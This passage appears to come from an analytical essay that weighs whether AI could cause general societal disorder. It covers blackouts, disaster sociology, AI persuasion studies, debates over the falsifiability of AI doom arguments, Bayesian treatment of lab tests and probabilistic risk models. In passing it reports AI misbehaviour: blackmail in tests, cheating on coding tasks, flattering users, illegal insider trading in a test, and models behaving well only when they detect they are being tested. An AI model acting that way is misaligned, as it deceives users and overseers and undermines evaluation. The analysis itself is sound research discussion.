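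The blackout also cut water pressure in Cleveland, stopped trains, and brought down mobile phone networks as their batteries ran out. A later study estimated that it caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City. But hospitals had generators, banks reopened, New York had little looting, and most people had power again within two days. The disruption spread from electricity to other services without growing at each step, so k between sectors was evidently well below 1. In 2005 Congress passed a law that led to compulsory reliability standards for the grid, the kind of correction that Jedlička thinks gets too little weight in the gradual accounts.

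A blackout in New York in July 1977 had gone very differently. Power was out for about a day, during which people looted or damaged more than 1,600 shops and started over 1,000 fires. The city had been close to bankruptcy, with high unemployment and fewer police. This comparison supports the idea, shared by Kasirzadeh and Bales, that the same kind of shock does more damage in a society already under strain. The blackouts also differed in other ways, such as the time of day, so the difference in outcomes can't be attributed to strain alone. Even in 1977, order returned when the power was restored.

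A day or two is too short to test for general disorder. Hurricane Maria comes closer to a test, because several essential services failed across all of Puerto Rico for a long time. The storm destroyed the grid in September 2017, and some customers waited almost eleven months for power. Water and communications also failed, and researchers estimated nearly 3,000 extra deaths in the following six months. Neighbours shared food and generators, and there was no general breakdown of public order. But engineers, money and supplies came from the mainland. If AI disrupted most of the world at once, there might be no unaffected place to send help.

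### How people behave in disasters

Kasirzadeh's scenario depends on people turning against each other after the power fails. Sociologists have studied behaviour in disasters since the 1950s and have consistently found that mass panic, meaning people fleeing or fighting to save themselves without regard for others, is rare. Fear is common, but people usually look for their families, help strangers and follow ordinary social rules.

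The sociologist Norris Johnson studied survivors' statements from a 1977 fire that killed 165 people at a Kentucky nightclub. He found that most people had moved in an orderly way and helped others, and that competition broke out mainly at the end, when some could no longer get out. Newspapers had blamed panic. At the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, more than 99% of the people below the floors hit by the planes escaped. John Drury and colleagues found that survivors of the 2005 London bombings reported a great deal of mutual help and little selfish behaviour.

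Officials who expect the public to panic can do more harm than the public does. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, exaggerated reports of looting and murder spread widely, and the mayor ordered police to leave search and rescue to deal with looters. Lee Clarke and Caron Chess call this sort of reaction "elite panic". It is another case in which expecting disorder caused it, and a rumour about AI could easily set off the same reaction.

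These findings make the riots in Kasirzadeh's scenario less likely in the first days. But most of the disasters studied were short and had an obvious physical cause, and people could count on help from elsewhere. When a company is to blame and the harm is slow or uncertain, communities often divide. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in 1989, researchers found years of stress, lawsuits and distrust between neighbours. An AI disaster could be more like an oil spill than an earthquake, because people would have companies and governments to blame and might disagree about whether AI was responsible.

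### Whether AI could turn people against each other

AI might also affect people's behaviour by persuading them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI systems competed against ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive, even when the experts chose their topics, prepared in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses.

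The AI's advantage seems to come from giving more information more quickly. After coaching, the experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and message length. In the last experiment, people decided whether to give real money to Save the Children, and the AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a UK fundraising firm. This is better evidence than a questionnaire because people acted on what they had heard.

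Persuading someone to give to a well-known charity is very different from persuading them to join a riot, which would mean overcoming their fear of arrest and the ordinary reluctance to hurt people. Participants in the experiment also typed to one partner at a time. Someone trying to cause unrest would first have to get people's attention, and would be competing with their friends, the news and other AI systems. The typed conversations may also have left out some of the canvassers' skill, since canvassers usually talk to people in person.

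Large political effects have also been hard to find. In early 2025, Bales judged that disinformation campaigns had plausibly had little effect on elections so far, but warned that this could change. The false stories behind the British riots of 2024 spread without a superhuman persuader. A better persuader might matter most just after a shocking event, when many people want an explanation and few facts are available.

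The same ability could help to restore order. A government or charity could use AI to answer thousands of frightened people at once, correct a rumour about a bank or explain where to find clean water. This would depend on people believing the source, and even a very persuasive AI may be no use to a government that nobody trusts. A more direct test would be to simulate an emergency in which some AI systems spread rumours and others try to correct them, then measure whether people still share supplies and follow safety advice.

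## Which premises can be tested

A simulated emergency could test one small part of the argument for disorder. Some critics think forecasts of AI catastrophe deserve little trust because nobody can test them until it is too late. The best-known version of this criticism concerns extinction, but it applies to any forecast of an unprecedented event.

### The charge of unfalsifiability

A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. For example, one black swan would contradict the claim that all swans are white. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is not falsifiable. The three critics run Mechanize, a company working to automate jobs, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

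*IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's central claim that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky and Soares think training gives AI systems strange drives that their makers can't predict, and that these drives become deadly once a system is powerful enough to act on them.

Barnett and colleagues want a theory that also predicts something about the weaker systems people can study now. They don't demand to see a hostile superintelligence, but they call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". Millions of people use AI every day in situations that its training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour is poor evidence, because developers trained the systems to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could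 just as easily suspect a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office of poisoning them, which is implausible without a specific reason to think so.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. People trust the coworker because they have long experience of coworkers who could have poisoned them and didn't, and nobody has similar experience with AI systems that could take over the world.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence about existing systems. They list six kinds of misbehaviour, including blackmail in tests, cheating on coding tasks and flattery of users, and attribute them to "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so "human drives" explain the list better. But people have done almost every kind of bad thing, which makes the "human drives" theory very hard to refute too. *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, by S.K.,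 describes a case that the "human drives" theory explains badly. OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post about it on Reddit. Neither side specified in advance which misbehaviour would support which theory, so the list does little to decide between them.

The distinction also matters less for disorder than for extinction, because a system that cheats only in the ways people do could still shut down a power company.

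### Replies to the charge

The claim that superintelligence would cause general disorder could in principle be proved false: someone could build one with current techniques and the world could still be in good order twenty years later. That result would come too late to help anyone decide whether to build it. The claim also needs a deadline to be testable, because "disorder will follow eventually" is compatible with any number of calm years. Amodei's warning about the internet does have a deadline, September 2027.

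Betting on the final event doesn't work well either. On the Effective Altruism Forum, two readers of Barnett and colleagues tried to agree on a bet. Money would be useless to the pessimist after a catastrophe, so he would receive $1,000 immediately and repay about twice as much, adjusted for stock market growth, if nothing terrible had happened by the end of 2034. The optimist thought there was about a 25% chance that something unrelated to AI would prevent him from being repaid, and well below a 1% chance of human extinction this century. The odds he would accept therefore depended mostly on whether he trusted a stranger to pay. A bet on something that could happen sooner, such as a cyberattack that closes hospitals for a month, would be more informative about AI.

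Another reply is that the theory itself may predict a lack of early warning. S.K. reasonably argues that today's systems have no reason to try to take over the world, because they couldn't succeed and can't survive without people. A bank clerk who will steal only when he is sure of getting away with it has, until then, the same spotless record as an honest one. So good behaviour needn't refute the theory, but this argument gives no reason to believe the theory.

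Yudkowsky has also argued that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. For example, anyone can predict that a chess program will beat a beginner, even though few people can predict its next move. But that prediction is reliable because people have watched chess programs win many thousands of games. Theories about endpoints also usually imply something about the time before. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can also predict where a telescope will find it next month.

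Optimists face the same demand. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep making AI safer by releasing it, watching for problems and correcting them, as they did from GPT-1 to GPT-5. One person might expect this to work for every future system, and another might expect it to fail only at superintelligence. Both predict the same behaviour from every earlier system, so observing those systems cannot favour either view. Neither person can claim near certainty from such observations.

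The objection that a prediction can't be falsified is considerably weaker against general disorder than against extinction, because disorder comes in degrees and most of its premises have small-scale versions that people can watch for, such as slower courts or longer outages. The exception is a scenario in which a single superintelligence suddenly disables everything without any earlier sign that it would.

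### What makes an observation informative

An observation supports a premise if it is more likely when the premise is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | premise true) / P(observation | premise false)

Suppose someone gives a premise a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4. They then observe something that is three times as likely if the premise is true as if it is false. The odds rise to 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. If the observation had been equally likely either way, the probability would have stayed at 20%, even if the observation was alarming.

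Optimists and pessimists both expect a badly designed reward to produce bad behaviour, so another example, however odd, barely changes the odds that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable. In 1998, for instance, researchers rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles, much like OpenAI's racing boat. A reader of Barnett and colleagues cites this to show that researchers knew about such failures before Yudkowsky began writing about friendly AI.

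Observations that share a cause also shouldn't be counted as separate pieces of evidence. Suppose each of the six items on Yudkowsky and Soares' list were 1.5 times as likely if their theory is true. Six independent items would multiply the odds by 1.5⁶, or about 11, and raise a probability of 20% to 74%. If all six had a single cause, they would raise it only to 27%. At least two of them, flattery and the encouragement of users' delusions, probably both result from training that rewards whatever users like.

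If seeing something would raise the probability of a premise, failing to see it must lower that probability. Suppose the observation in the first example has a 60% chance of appearing if the premise is true and a 20% chance if it is false. If it doesn't appear, the odds fall from 1:4 (20%) to 1:8 (11%). A person who would move to 43% after bad behaviour but stay at 20% after good behaviour is making a mistake, as are optimists who count good behaviour as evidence but ignore bad behaviour.

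### Misbehaviour in a laboratory test

Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this reasoning. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on their book's website, they point out that a truly helpful AI and one with odd drives would both be helpful in ordinary use. Researchers can tell them apart only in unusual cases, so they have to create such cases.

*Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* discusses one such test, in which a model working as a stock trader had the chance to trade illegally on inside information. The rate of insider trading was nearly 0% when the model's instructions strongly discouraged this kind of behaviour and nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. According to the essay, real trading companies often take legal risks, so a model without clear instructions has to guess what its users want.

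Consider the premise that very capable systems trained by current methods would pursue unintended goals even against clear instructions, and again start at 20%. The chances in this table are invented:

| Result of the test | Chance if the premise is true | Chance if it is false | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model breaks the rule under vague instructions | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| Model breaks the rule under clear instructions | 30% | 5% | 60% |
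| Model obeys clear instructions | 70% | 95% | 16% |
| Model obeys clear instructions but can tell it is in a test | 93% | 95% | 20% |

The same illegal trade is strong evidence if the instructions were clear but weak evidence if they were vague. The last row reflects S.K.'s point that current models probably know when they are being tested. A misaligned model that recognised the test would usually behave well, so good behaviour would show almost nothing. With the numbers in that row, bad behaviour would also be weak evidence, because its probability is 7% if the premise is true and 5% if it is false. S.K.'s point is therefore a reason for more caution about alarming test results as well as reassuring ones.

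Another reader of the forum complains that critics dismiss laboratory misbehaviour as a toy example, when researchers only wanted to show that it was possible. Such a demonstration can support a claim about what AI *could* do, but a claim about what it *would* do requires some idea of how often the behaviour occurs when nobody has designed the situation to produce it. The attack on Hugging Face was more informative about this, because OpenAI had set the agents impossible tasks by accident.

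### The five premises sorted

Some of the five premises are only partly measurable, so the table separates the measurable part from the rest. The thresholds are judgements, and their exact values matter less than setting them before the results are in, because Barnett and colleagues' most serious complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares explain data only after the fact.

| Premise | Measure | Result that would count against it |
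|---|---|---|
| **Measurable now** | | |
| People use very capable AI widely (part of premise 1) | Share of essential work that AI does without a person checking it | Share stays below a tenth through 2030 while models keep improving |
| AI weakens government (premise 3) | Time to a decision, share of decisions overturned, share of taxes collected | All three hold steady while AI-assisted filings double |
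| AI removes work faster than people can replace the income (premise 3) | Total income of displaced workers, including benefits | Most regain their old income within two years |
| **Testable by proxy** | | |
| Change outruns adaptive capacity (premise 2) | Time from a new AI-related harm to a working remedy | Remedies come faster with each generation of models |
| Attackers or uncontrolled systems disable services (premise 3) | Time to restore a service in an exercise while AI attackers keep interfering | Operators succeed within a day against the best models, several years in a row |
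| **Supported only by historical analogy** | | |
| Nationwide loss of work causes lasting unrest (premise 3) | Unrest in the countries that lose most work to AI | No more unrest than in similar countries that lose little |
| Harms spread between sectors (premise 4) | Other services that fail during a long outage, and for how long | Other services recover quickly, even where they depend on the same AI model |
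| **Not observable before the event** | | |
| Superintelligence arrives (part of premise 1) | None; progress on tasks that need judgement is a rough guide | Years without such progress would count only against an early arrival |
| Countermeasures fail against superintelligence (premise 5) | None; trials in which a weak AI supervises a much stronger one are a rough guide | The weak supervisor keeps control as the gap in ability grows |

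"Measurable now" means that something could be measured today, even if nobody is measuring it. Governments publish figures on taxes and court delays, for example, but apparently not on unchecked AI work.

New research would probably be most useful on the fourth premise, because almost all the evidence for it comes from past disasters that didn't involve AI. A government could test it without a superintelligence by running an exercise in which electricity, banking and hospitals all lose the same AI supplier for two weeks, and recording which sectors can't restart until another does. An exercise can't reproduce real fear or exhaustion, but it can show where one sector's backup plan relies on another's.

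### From current systems to superintelligence

Nearly every result in the table would come from systems weaker than superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think the most important difference is between "before", when an AI is too weak to defeat humanity, and "after", when it is strong enough to. Engineers can test their methods only before, but the methods have to work after, on the first try. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Joe Carlsmith calls a version of this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

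Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is such a sharp divide. Their example is Microsoft, which is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but couldn't take over the world. They expect AI to pass through a similar middle range, where it can resist control in some circumstances but people can still notice problems and correct them. One reader of the essay replies that a gradual rise in intelligence might still bring a sudden rise in power, because early humans were cleverer than other animals for a long time without dominating them, and then *Homo sapiens* quickly did.

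*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests another approach, in which people would need to make only the first human-level systems trustworthy. Those systems would build slightly more capable successors that they could still trust, and so on. Small steps are easier to test than one large step, but small errors accumulate. If each step had a 99% chance of preserving the right goals, fifty steps would have a 61% chance. At 99.9% per step, the chance would be 95%. Researchers would have to run a very large number of trials to tell 99% from 99.9%, and their results would apply only to the steps already taken.

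People can, however, test how well they extrapolate. Before a company releases a model, optimists and pessimists could each use its predecessors' behavior to predict how often it will cheat, disobey clear instructions or hide what it has done. A group that predicted four generations well would deserve some trust about the fifth, but much less about a far more capable system.

The same method could test whether training produces predictable goals. Barnett and colleagues expect it to, because training adjusts every connection in a network, whereas natural selection could shape human brains only through genes. A critic on the forum replies that adjusting every connection doesn't give developers fine control, because they do it with a fairly simple reward. Researchers could train many small models towards known goals, put them in unfamiliar situations and see whose predictions were more accurate.

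Yudkowsky and Soares could name more experiments that would test their premises. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, they argue that language models swap between personas, so what matters is the machinery that chooses the persona. That may be right, but their answer would be much stronger if they named an experiment that could show the machinery to be safe.

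Because a society may recover from general disorder, the lack of a second chance is mainly a problem for forecasts of permanent outcomes.

### When prevention succeeds

If a warning persuades people to act and no disaster follows, the warning may have been right or the danger may never have existed. Before January 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers that might misread the new year's date. Very little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs were necessary. The best evidence comes from comparing countries: Italy and South Korea, for example, prepared less than the United States and also had few problems. That comparison is imperfect, though, because countries that did little could still buy software that others had already repaired.

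AI would be harder to study this way, because a few companies supply most of the world and a safeguard they adopt reaches nearly everyone at once. Researchers can still study near misses, as aviation investigators do, or test what happens in a simulation when a safeguard is switched off. Forecasters can also make conditional predictions, such as "Hospitals that don't keep manual backups will have longer outages." That prediction can still be tested after many hospitals have adopted backups, as long as some haven't.

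### Smaller quantities that people can estimate

Sienicki and Sienicki propose replacing one impossible question, the probability that AI causes extinction, with narrower ones:

- the probability that people detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time;
- the probability that they stop it, given that they detected it in time;
- the probability that essential functions survive or recover after a specified disruption.

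All three suit general disorder even better than extinction, because services fail and recover often enough for people to collect data. Suppose, for illustration, that operators detect 90% of dangerous incidents in time and stop 90% of those they detect. They then stop 81% of all incidents. If services recover within a week from 80% of the rest, just under 4% of all incidents cause a longer disruption. Raising the recovery share to 90% would halve that figure, even if operators stopped no more incidents.

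The definitions have to be strict. Sienicki and Sienicki count detection as timely only if an effective response is still possible. By that standard, OpenAI didn't detect the Hugging Face attack in time, because it noticed unusual activity only after the attack had wound down. False alarms also matter, because staff who get hundreds a day will start to ignore alarms. A good outcome after an intervention doesn't prove that the intervention worked, so researchers need comparable cases in which nobody intervened.

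Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that recovery rates from local incidents can't be used directly to estimate recovery from a civilisation-scale disruption, when there might be no unaffected place that could send help.

Their idea of a "capability–control gap", the difference between what AI can do and people's capacity to control it, is much harder to test. They accept that neither quantity has an agreed scale, and until both do, no measurement could show whether the gap is growing.

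### Disputes about what counts as evidence

Better measurements would help only if people accepted them as relevant. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down arguments about AI from Lex Fridman Podcast interviews between 2018 and March 2026. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values, then compared pairs of optimists and pessimists to find where their reasoning first diverged.

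On existential risk, claims about causes made up 40% of these root disagreements and forecasts 26%. Current facts made up 19%, about half the share expected from how often speakers mentioned them. On jobs, forecasts made up 48%. Koçak and colleagues think evidence can eventually narrow disagreements about forecasts and causes, but that people who disagree about values have to negotiate. That is fairly encouraging for the premises about work, since new employment data come out every month.

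Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and they may leave out their real reasons. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this confirms only that the models summarised the speakers accurately, not that the models classified the disagreements correctly.

Koçak and colleagues classify a dispute between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy as a disagreement about facts, but it doesn't fit their categories very well. LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, argued that every technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, answered that an existential failure leaves no second chance, unlike a failure in cybersecurity. They could agree on the entire history of countermeasures and still disagree about whether it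 is evidence about superintelligence. More examples of successful countermeasures wouldn't persuade Yampolskiy if they all came from cases in which people could recover from the first failure.

A better test would use cases in which the first failure was hard to reverse, such as the spread of introduced species. Australian officials released cane toads in 1935 to control beetles in sugar cane, and the toads are still spreading despite decades of attempts to stop them. If countermeasures usually came too late in such cases, LeCun's historical pattern would be less reassuring about an AI system that could copy itself. If they usually worked, Yampolskiy would have to explain why AI would be different.

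## How probabilities and risk estimates are calculated

An estimate for the whole claim has to combine the evidence about all of its premises. Philosophers usually write the argument as numbered steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. Engineers break a disaster into events and estimate how often each event happens and how much damage it does. Nobody seems to have published such a calculation for general disorder. Existing calculations cover extinction, disempowerment and particular kinds of attack, but the same methods could in principle apply to parts of the argument for disorder.

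### Arguments with two premises and with four

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Destroy" here includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a future in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. The argument covers a period of a few thousand years.

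The three philosophers then identify four main ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity, or humanity might ban the research. If powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system with the goal of doing so. Humanity survives if any one of these four layers of safety holds. To calculate the risk, they estimate how likely each layer is to fail if all the earlier ones have failed, then multiply the four probabilities.

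If each of the four layers had a 50% chance of holding, the chance of destruction would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. For a 1% chance, each layer would need about a 68% chance of holding. Cappelen and colleagues argue that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence to rule out any significant risk. 68% doesn't seem unreasonable in itself, but a 1% chance of losing humanity would still be a very serious risk. It is also hard to justify 68% for a later layer if the earlier ones have failed. For example, a world that couldn't agree on a ban may also be bad at oversight.

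Humanity could survive in this sense and still go through years of general disorder. Governments would probably be most willing to ban AI research after a terrible accident, and Cappelen and colleagues suggest using accidents to win support for a ban. An accident that saved humanity by leading to a ban could itself be a breakdown of essential services across several countries.

A longer argument concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. It has four substantive premises: people will be able to build AI capable of disempowering humanity; if they can build it, they will; some of it will be misaligned; and this misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity. The conclusion follows because "capable" here means that the AI would succeed if it tried. The first premise is therefore very demanding, since it assumes both that the AI would have the necessary abilities and that everything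 people might do to defend themselves would fail.

If all the premises of a valid argument are true, its conclusion is also true. The conclusion is therefore at least as probable as all the premises being true together, and it may be more probable because it could also come true in some other way.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimates a probability for each step of his argument. He considers AI systems that make plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Such systems need not be superintelligent. Each probability in the table is conditional on the steps above it having happened, and the last column shows the product of all the probabilities up to and including that row.

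| Step, by 2070 | Probability | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
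| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that causes a catastrophe without meeting all six conditions. He calls the estimate unstable. His central figure varied between about 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations he had in mind. When he used low and high probabilities for all six conditions, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

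In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, but fairly small changes to several steps would be enough to double the earlier one. For example, raising the two 65% figures to 77% and the two 40% figures to 47% gives almost exactly 10%.

The question about disorder assumes that superintelligence arrives, so the 65% probability of arrival does not apply. The other five steps together give about 8%. That figure is for permanent disempowerment rather than disorder, and for systems weaker than superintelligence.

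Carlsmith's numbers imply a 14% chance of more than $1 trillion in damage, an outcome closer to disorder. He compares that damage to about six Hurricane Katrinas. But he also cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and American institutions contained the pandemic, so $1 trillion in damage could be disruption rather than disorder. His calculation also leaves out disorder caused by unemployment or by people who misuse AI. It therefore doesn't show whether 14% is too high or too low as an estimate of general disorder.

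### Why long chains can mislead

The rule for combining two events, A and B, is:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The last term is the probability of B given that A has happened.

An example with invented numbers shows how much that condition matters in a long chain. Suppose a country's institutions are equally likely to be strong or weak, and each of four premises has a 20% chance of being true if they are strong and an 80% chance if they are weak. The chance that all four premises are true is half of 0.2⁴ plus half of 0.8⁴, or about 21%. Each premise has a 50% chance on its own, but multiplying four of these gives only 6%, which is too low because the premises tend to be true together. Anyone who learned that three of the premises were true should be almost certain that the institutions were weak and give the fourth premise a 79% chance. Imagining that situation properly takes some effort,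 and people who don't make it will give an estimate too close to 50%.

Carlsmith lists this among the possible biases in his method. Another is that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so a longer list of premises produces a lower overall probability. An author could make almost any conclusion look unlikely by dividing it into enough premises. Ten premises at 90% each give an overall probability of 35%, and twenty give 12%.

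As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and got 4.6%. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but he admits he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises, so the two estimates aren't independent.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith should ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how a catastrophe might happen. The reviewer expects Carlsmith's framing to bias people towards low estimates of the risk. If safety required five things to go right, and each had a 90% chance given the others, humanity would have only a 59% chance of reaching safety.

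Carlsmith answered a similar objection in the online discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He accepted that splitting a claim into steps can mislead, but pointed out that leaving it whole can hide how many things have to be true. Both concerns are valid, and the best remedy is probably to calculate the probability of catastrophe and the probability of safety separately, each from its own steps. If the steps to catastrophe give 5% and the steps to safety give 59%, the remaining 36% is unexplained. Either some of the numbers are wrong or some outcomes fit neither set of steps.

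### How pathways add up

Steps in a chain multiply because all of them have to happen. The argument for disorder also has alternatives, since weakened government, loss of work and attacks could each start the trouble. Suppose that one pathway has a 10% chance of operating and another has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one operates depends on how they are related:

- If they are independent, it is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 28%. Adding 10% and 20% would give 30%, because it counts the 2% of cases in which both operate twice.
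- If every case of the rarer pathway is also a case of the other, it is 20%. This would happen, for instance, if unemployment brought disorder only where government had already weakened.
- If the two can never occur together, it is 30%.

The method of combining probabilities makes little difference with two pathways, but a large one with ten. If each of the ten has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one operates is 89% if they are independent and 20% if they overlap completely, while simple addition gives an impossible 200%. Long lists of possible harms can therefore make disaster seem almost inevitable when many of the items are versions of the same event. The real pathways to disorder have common causes, such as fast change and slow institutions, so the true figure probably lies between complete overlap and independence. That figure would still be only the chance that at least one pathway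 operates. General disorder also requires the harm to spread and countermeasures to fail.

### Fault trees and event trees

Engineers use the same arithmetic to combine the probabilities of events. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to the nuclear and aerospace industries. The US nuclear regulator's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees.

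A fault tree starts with the outcome people want to avoid and works backwards to its causes. For example, a hospital loses power for a week if the grid fails for a week *and* the hospital's backup fails. The backup fails if the generator breaks down *or* the fuel runs out. Suppose the grid has a 1% chance of failing for a week in a given year, and during that week the generator has a 10% chance of breaking down and the fuel has a 20% chance of running out. If these events are independent, the backup has a 28% chance of failing during the outage, and the hospital has a 0.28% chance of losing power for a week in any year.

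An event tree starts with the grid failure and works forwards. The generator keeps running in 90% of cases and fuel arrives in 80% of those, so the hospital keeps its power in 72% of week-long outages. Engineers can then estimate the harm at the end of each branch.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the failures are independent. Fuel depots need electricity for their pumps, and suppliers need working payment systems. If a week without grid power raised the chance of running out of fuel from 20% to 60%, the backup would fail 64% of the time and the hospital's annual risk would more than double, to 0.64%. This is a small example of the premise that harms spread between sectors, and the tree includes the link between power and fuel only if somebody thinks of it. In 2011 a single tsunami disabled nearly all the backup generators at the Fukushima nuclear plant, and three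 reactors melted down.

Bayesian networks are a partial solution. These diagrams show which events influence which others, so one cause, such as an AI supplier that hospitals and banks share, can raise several probabilities at once. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using them to set limits on cyber risk. But Bayesian networks need far more numbers than a simple chain does. If an event has five possible causes, each present or absent, there are 32 combinations, and without simplifying assumptions someone must estimate the event's probability for each.

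To turn the probabilities into a measure of risk, analysts multiply three quantities:

risk = frequency × probability × harm

Frequency is how often something starts the chain of events, probability is the chance that the chain runs to the end, and harm is the damage if it does. If attackers made 200 attempts a year on power companies, succeeded in 0.5% of them and did $2 billion of damage each time, the expected loss would be $2 billion a year. AI could affect all three. If it doubled the attempts, raised the success rate by half and increased the damage by a fifth, the expected loss would rise 3.6-fold, because the three changes multiply.

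The expected loss is $2 billion a year whether there is one $2 billion outage every year or one $200 billion catastrophe every century. Power companies and governments could contain the yearly outages, but the rare catastrophe is much more likely to lead to general disorder.

### SaferAI's six steps

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that capability is only a source of risk. A test score can support an estimate of harm only when the calculation also includes information about attackers, targets and defences.

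SaferAI, a nonprofit where most of that paper's contributors work, has developed such a calculation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. **Choose the scenarios.** Their lists of attackers, targets and types of attack give 560 combinations. They remove the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded military targets, and keep a small set that represents the rest.
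2. **Build a model of each scenario.** It contains the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack.
3. **Estimate the risk without AI**, mostly from past incidents.
4. **Choose indicators of what AI can do.** These are mainly benchmarks, which are cheap to run on each new model.
5. **Estimate the uplift.** Experts consider an AI model that can solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty, and estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a particular kind of malware with it. They repeat this for about five levels of difficulty.
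6. **Combine the estimates.** A computer draws a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges, calculates the damage, and does this many times.

The repeated draws, known as Monte Carlo simulation, produce a range of results. An analyst could then be 90% confident, for instance, that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion with a model that scores above a certain level.

The estimated risk depends on how the computer combines the experts' answers. Suppose one expert thinks attackers have a 90% chance of getting into a network and a 10% chance of then disabling it, and another puts these chances at 10% and 90%. Each of them gives a complete attack a 9% chance. If the computer first averaged their answers for each stage, it would get 50% for both and calculate a 25% chance of a complete attack, which neither expert believes. Murray and colleagues avoid this by taking all the values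 in a given draw from the same expert.

SaferAI's companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to nine cyber attack scenarios, using estimates from human experts and from language models simulating experts. The results indicate that AI systematically helps attackers by making attacks faster and more effective and letting them reach more targets. The reasons differ between scenarios, so no single defence would remove all of this advantage.

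One of the models makes a testable prediction about attackers in the middle of a five-level scale that runs from hobbyists to the most capable states. It predicts that once AI can solve nearly all the tasks in BountyBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the number of double-extortion attacks per group will rise substantially. In these attacks, criminals lock a victim's data and also threaten to publish it. Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice.

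The method is less suited to superintelligence. It covers roughly the next 12 months and favours attacks that resemble past ones. A superintelligence would presumably solve every task in a benchmark, and a perfect score wouldn't show how far its ability extends beyond the hardest task. The estimates may also be too low where extreme losses dominate, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average loss and omit much of the variation around it. The models also keep the number of attackers constant as success becomes more likely, though Murray and colleagues acknowledge that it would probably rise.

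### Bands instead of exact figures

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) doubt that precise probabilities make sense for advanced AI. Engineers can estimate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its generators, transformers and lines, but a neural network can't be divided into components with known failure rates. It may also fail in ways its designers never considered, much like a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

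Their framework therefore starts with a taxonomy of an AI system's aspects, in four groups:

- capabilities, or what the system can do;
- domain knowledge, or what it knows about particular subjects;
- affordances, or the tools, access and opportunities it has;
- impact domains, or the parts of the world it could affect.

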